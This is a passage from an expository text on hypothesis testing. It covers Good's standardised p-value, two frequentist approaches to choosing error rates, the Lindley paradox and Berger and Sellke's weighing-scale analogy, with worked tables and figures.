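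Good also proposed a correction that multiplies the p-value by √n/10 and caps the result at 1/2. The result, called a standardised p-value, is the one that would carry similar weight in a sample of 100. It is about 0.13 for the 16,700 tosses and 0.31 for the experiment with random event generators, whose original p-value was 0.0003. The user does not have to state a prior, but Good took the factor of √n from the behaviour of Bayes factors and described the result as a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Casella and Berger declined to endorse the correction.

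### Two frequentists

A frequentist judges a method by how often it leads to errors in repeated use and does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. A test can err by rejecting a true null, at the false-alarm rate α, or by keeping a false one, at the miss rate β. Wagenmakers and Ly imagine two frequentists. One fixes α at 5% and makes β as small as possible. The other minimises λα + β, where λ is the importance of a false alarm relative to a miss.

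Suppose that theory allows only two values, θ = 0 and θ = 0.1, with σ = 1. The second frequentist should reject zero whenever the data are more than λ times as probable under 0.1 as under zero. In terms of z, the cut-off is

z = 0.1√n/2 + ln(λ)/(0.1√n).

The next table sets λ = 1, so that both errors count equally.

| Measurements | Miss rate with α fixed at 5% | Cut-off that minimises α + β | α and β at that cut-off |
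|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36% | 1.0 | 16% each |
| 1,082 | 5% | 1.645 | 5% each |
| 2,500 | 0.04% | 2.5 | 0.6% each |
| 10,000 | negligible | 5.0 | 0.00003% each |

The first frequentist's cut-off is 1.645 in every row. With 10,000 measurements and z = 3, the first frequentist rejects zero and the second keeps it. The sample mean is 0.03, much closer to 0 than to 0.1, and the data favour zero by almost 500 million to 1. With this many measurements, the first frequentist is accepting a false alarm in one experiment out of twenty to avoid misses that would almost never happen. Making false alarms ten times as important raises the second frequentist's cut-off only from 5.0 to 5.2. In the smallest experiment, by contrast, only the second frequentist rejects zero at z = 1.3.

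This example requires no prior or belief about the null. The disagreement is about what a test should achieve, and frequentist theory permits either goal. Lindley observed in 1957 that the theory of Neyman and Pearson, who introduced the two error rates, does not justify keeping the significance level fixed. Wagenmakers and Ly report that Egon Pearson thought it "quite legitimate" to accept a little less power in a large sample in return for fewer false alarms.

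The comparison becomes harder when the alternative is every value other than zero. A reviewer of Wagenmakers and Ly's paper objected that the miss rate then depends on the true θ, and that frequentist theory provides no way to average over it. The objection is serious because, for effects close enough to zero, a test rejects hardly more often than it does under the null, so the miss rate approaches 1 − α. If the second frequentist guards against the worst case, α + β equals 1 for every cut-off, and the goal cannot help in choosing one.

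To get an answer, the second frequentist must specify either the smallest effect worth detecting, which gives the test separated values to compare again, or how often effects of each size occur. Jeffreys used such frequencies in 1939 and showed that if they match the Bayesian's prior, a cut-off at a Bayes factor of 1 gives the fewest mistakes in total. Suppose that half of all nulls are true, that real effects follow the normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that each experiment has 10,000 measurements. A two-sided cut-off of 1.96 then gives the wrong answer in about 3.3% of experiments, while a cut-off of 3.035, where the Bayes factor is 1, does so in about 1.3%. The frequencies of true nulls and of effect sizes are facts about a series of experiments rather than opinions, but they enter the calculation in the same way as the lump and the alternative prior.

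In that series of experiments, only about 4.8% of the results beyond 1.96 come from true nulls, so the usual test looks reliable. But among results almost exactly at 1.96, about 94% come from true nulls. Berger and Sellke attribute much of the conflict between p-values and posterior probabilities to this difference. A Bayesian who learned only that a result was significant would give the null a probability close to the p-value, even with a lump of 50% prior probability on it. Berger and Sellke compare this to a weighing scale that sometimes sticks at 100. Someone reading a stuck scale knows only that the true weight is above 100, possibly far above, which is stronger evidence of a heavy object than a reading of exactly 100 on a working scale.
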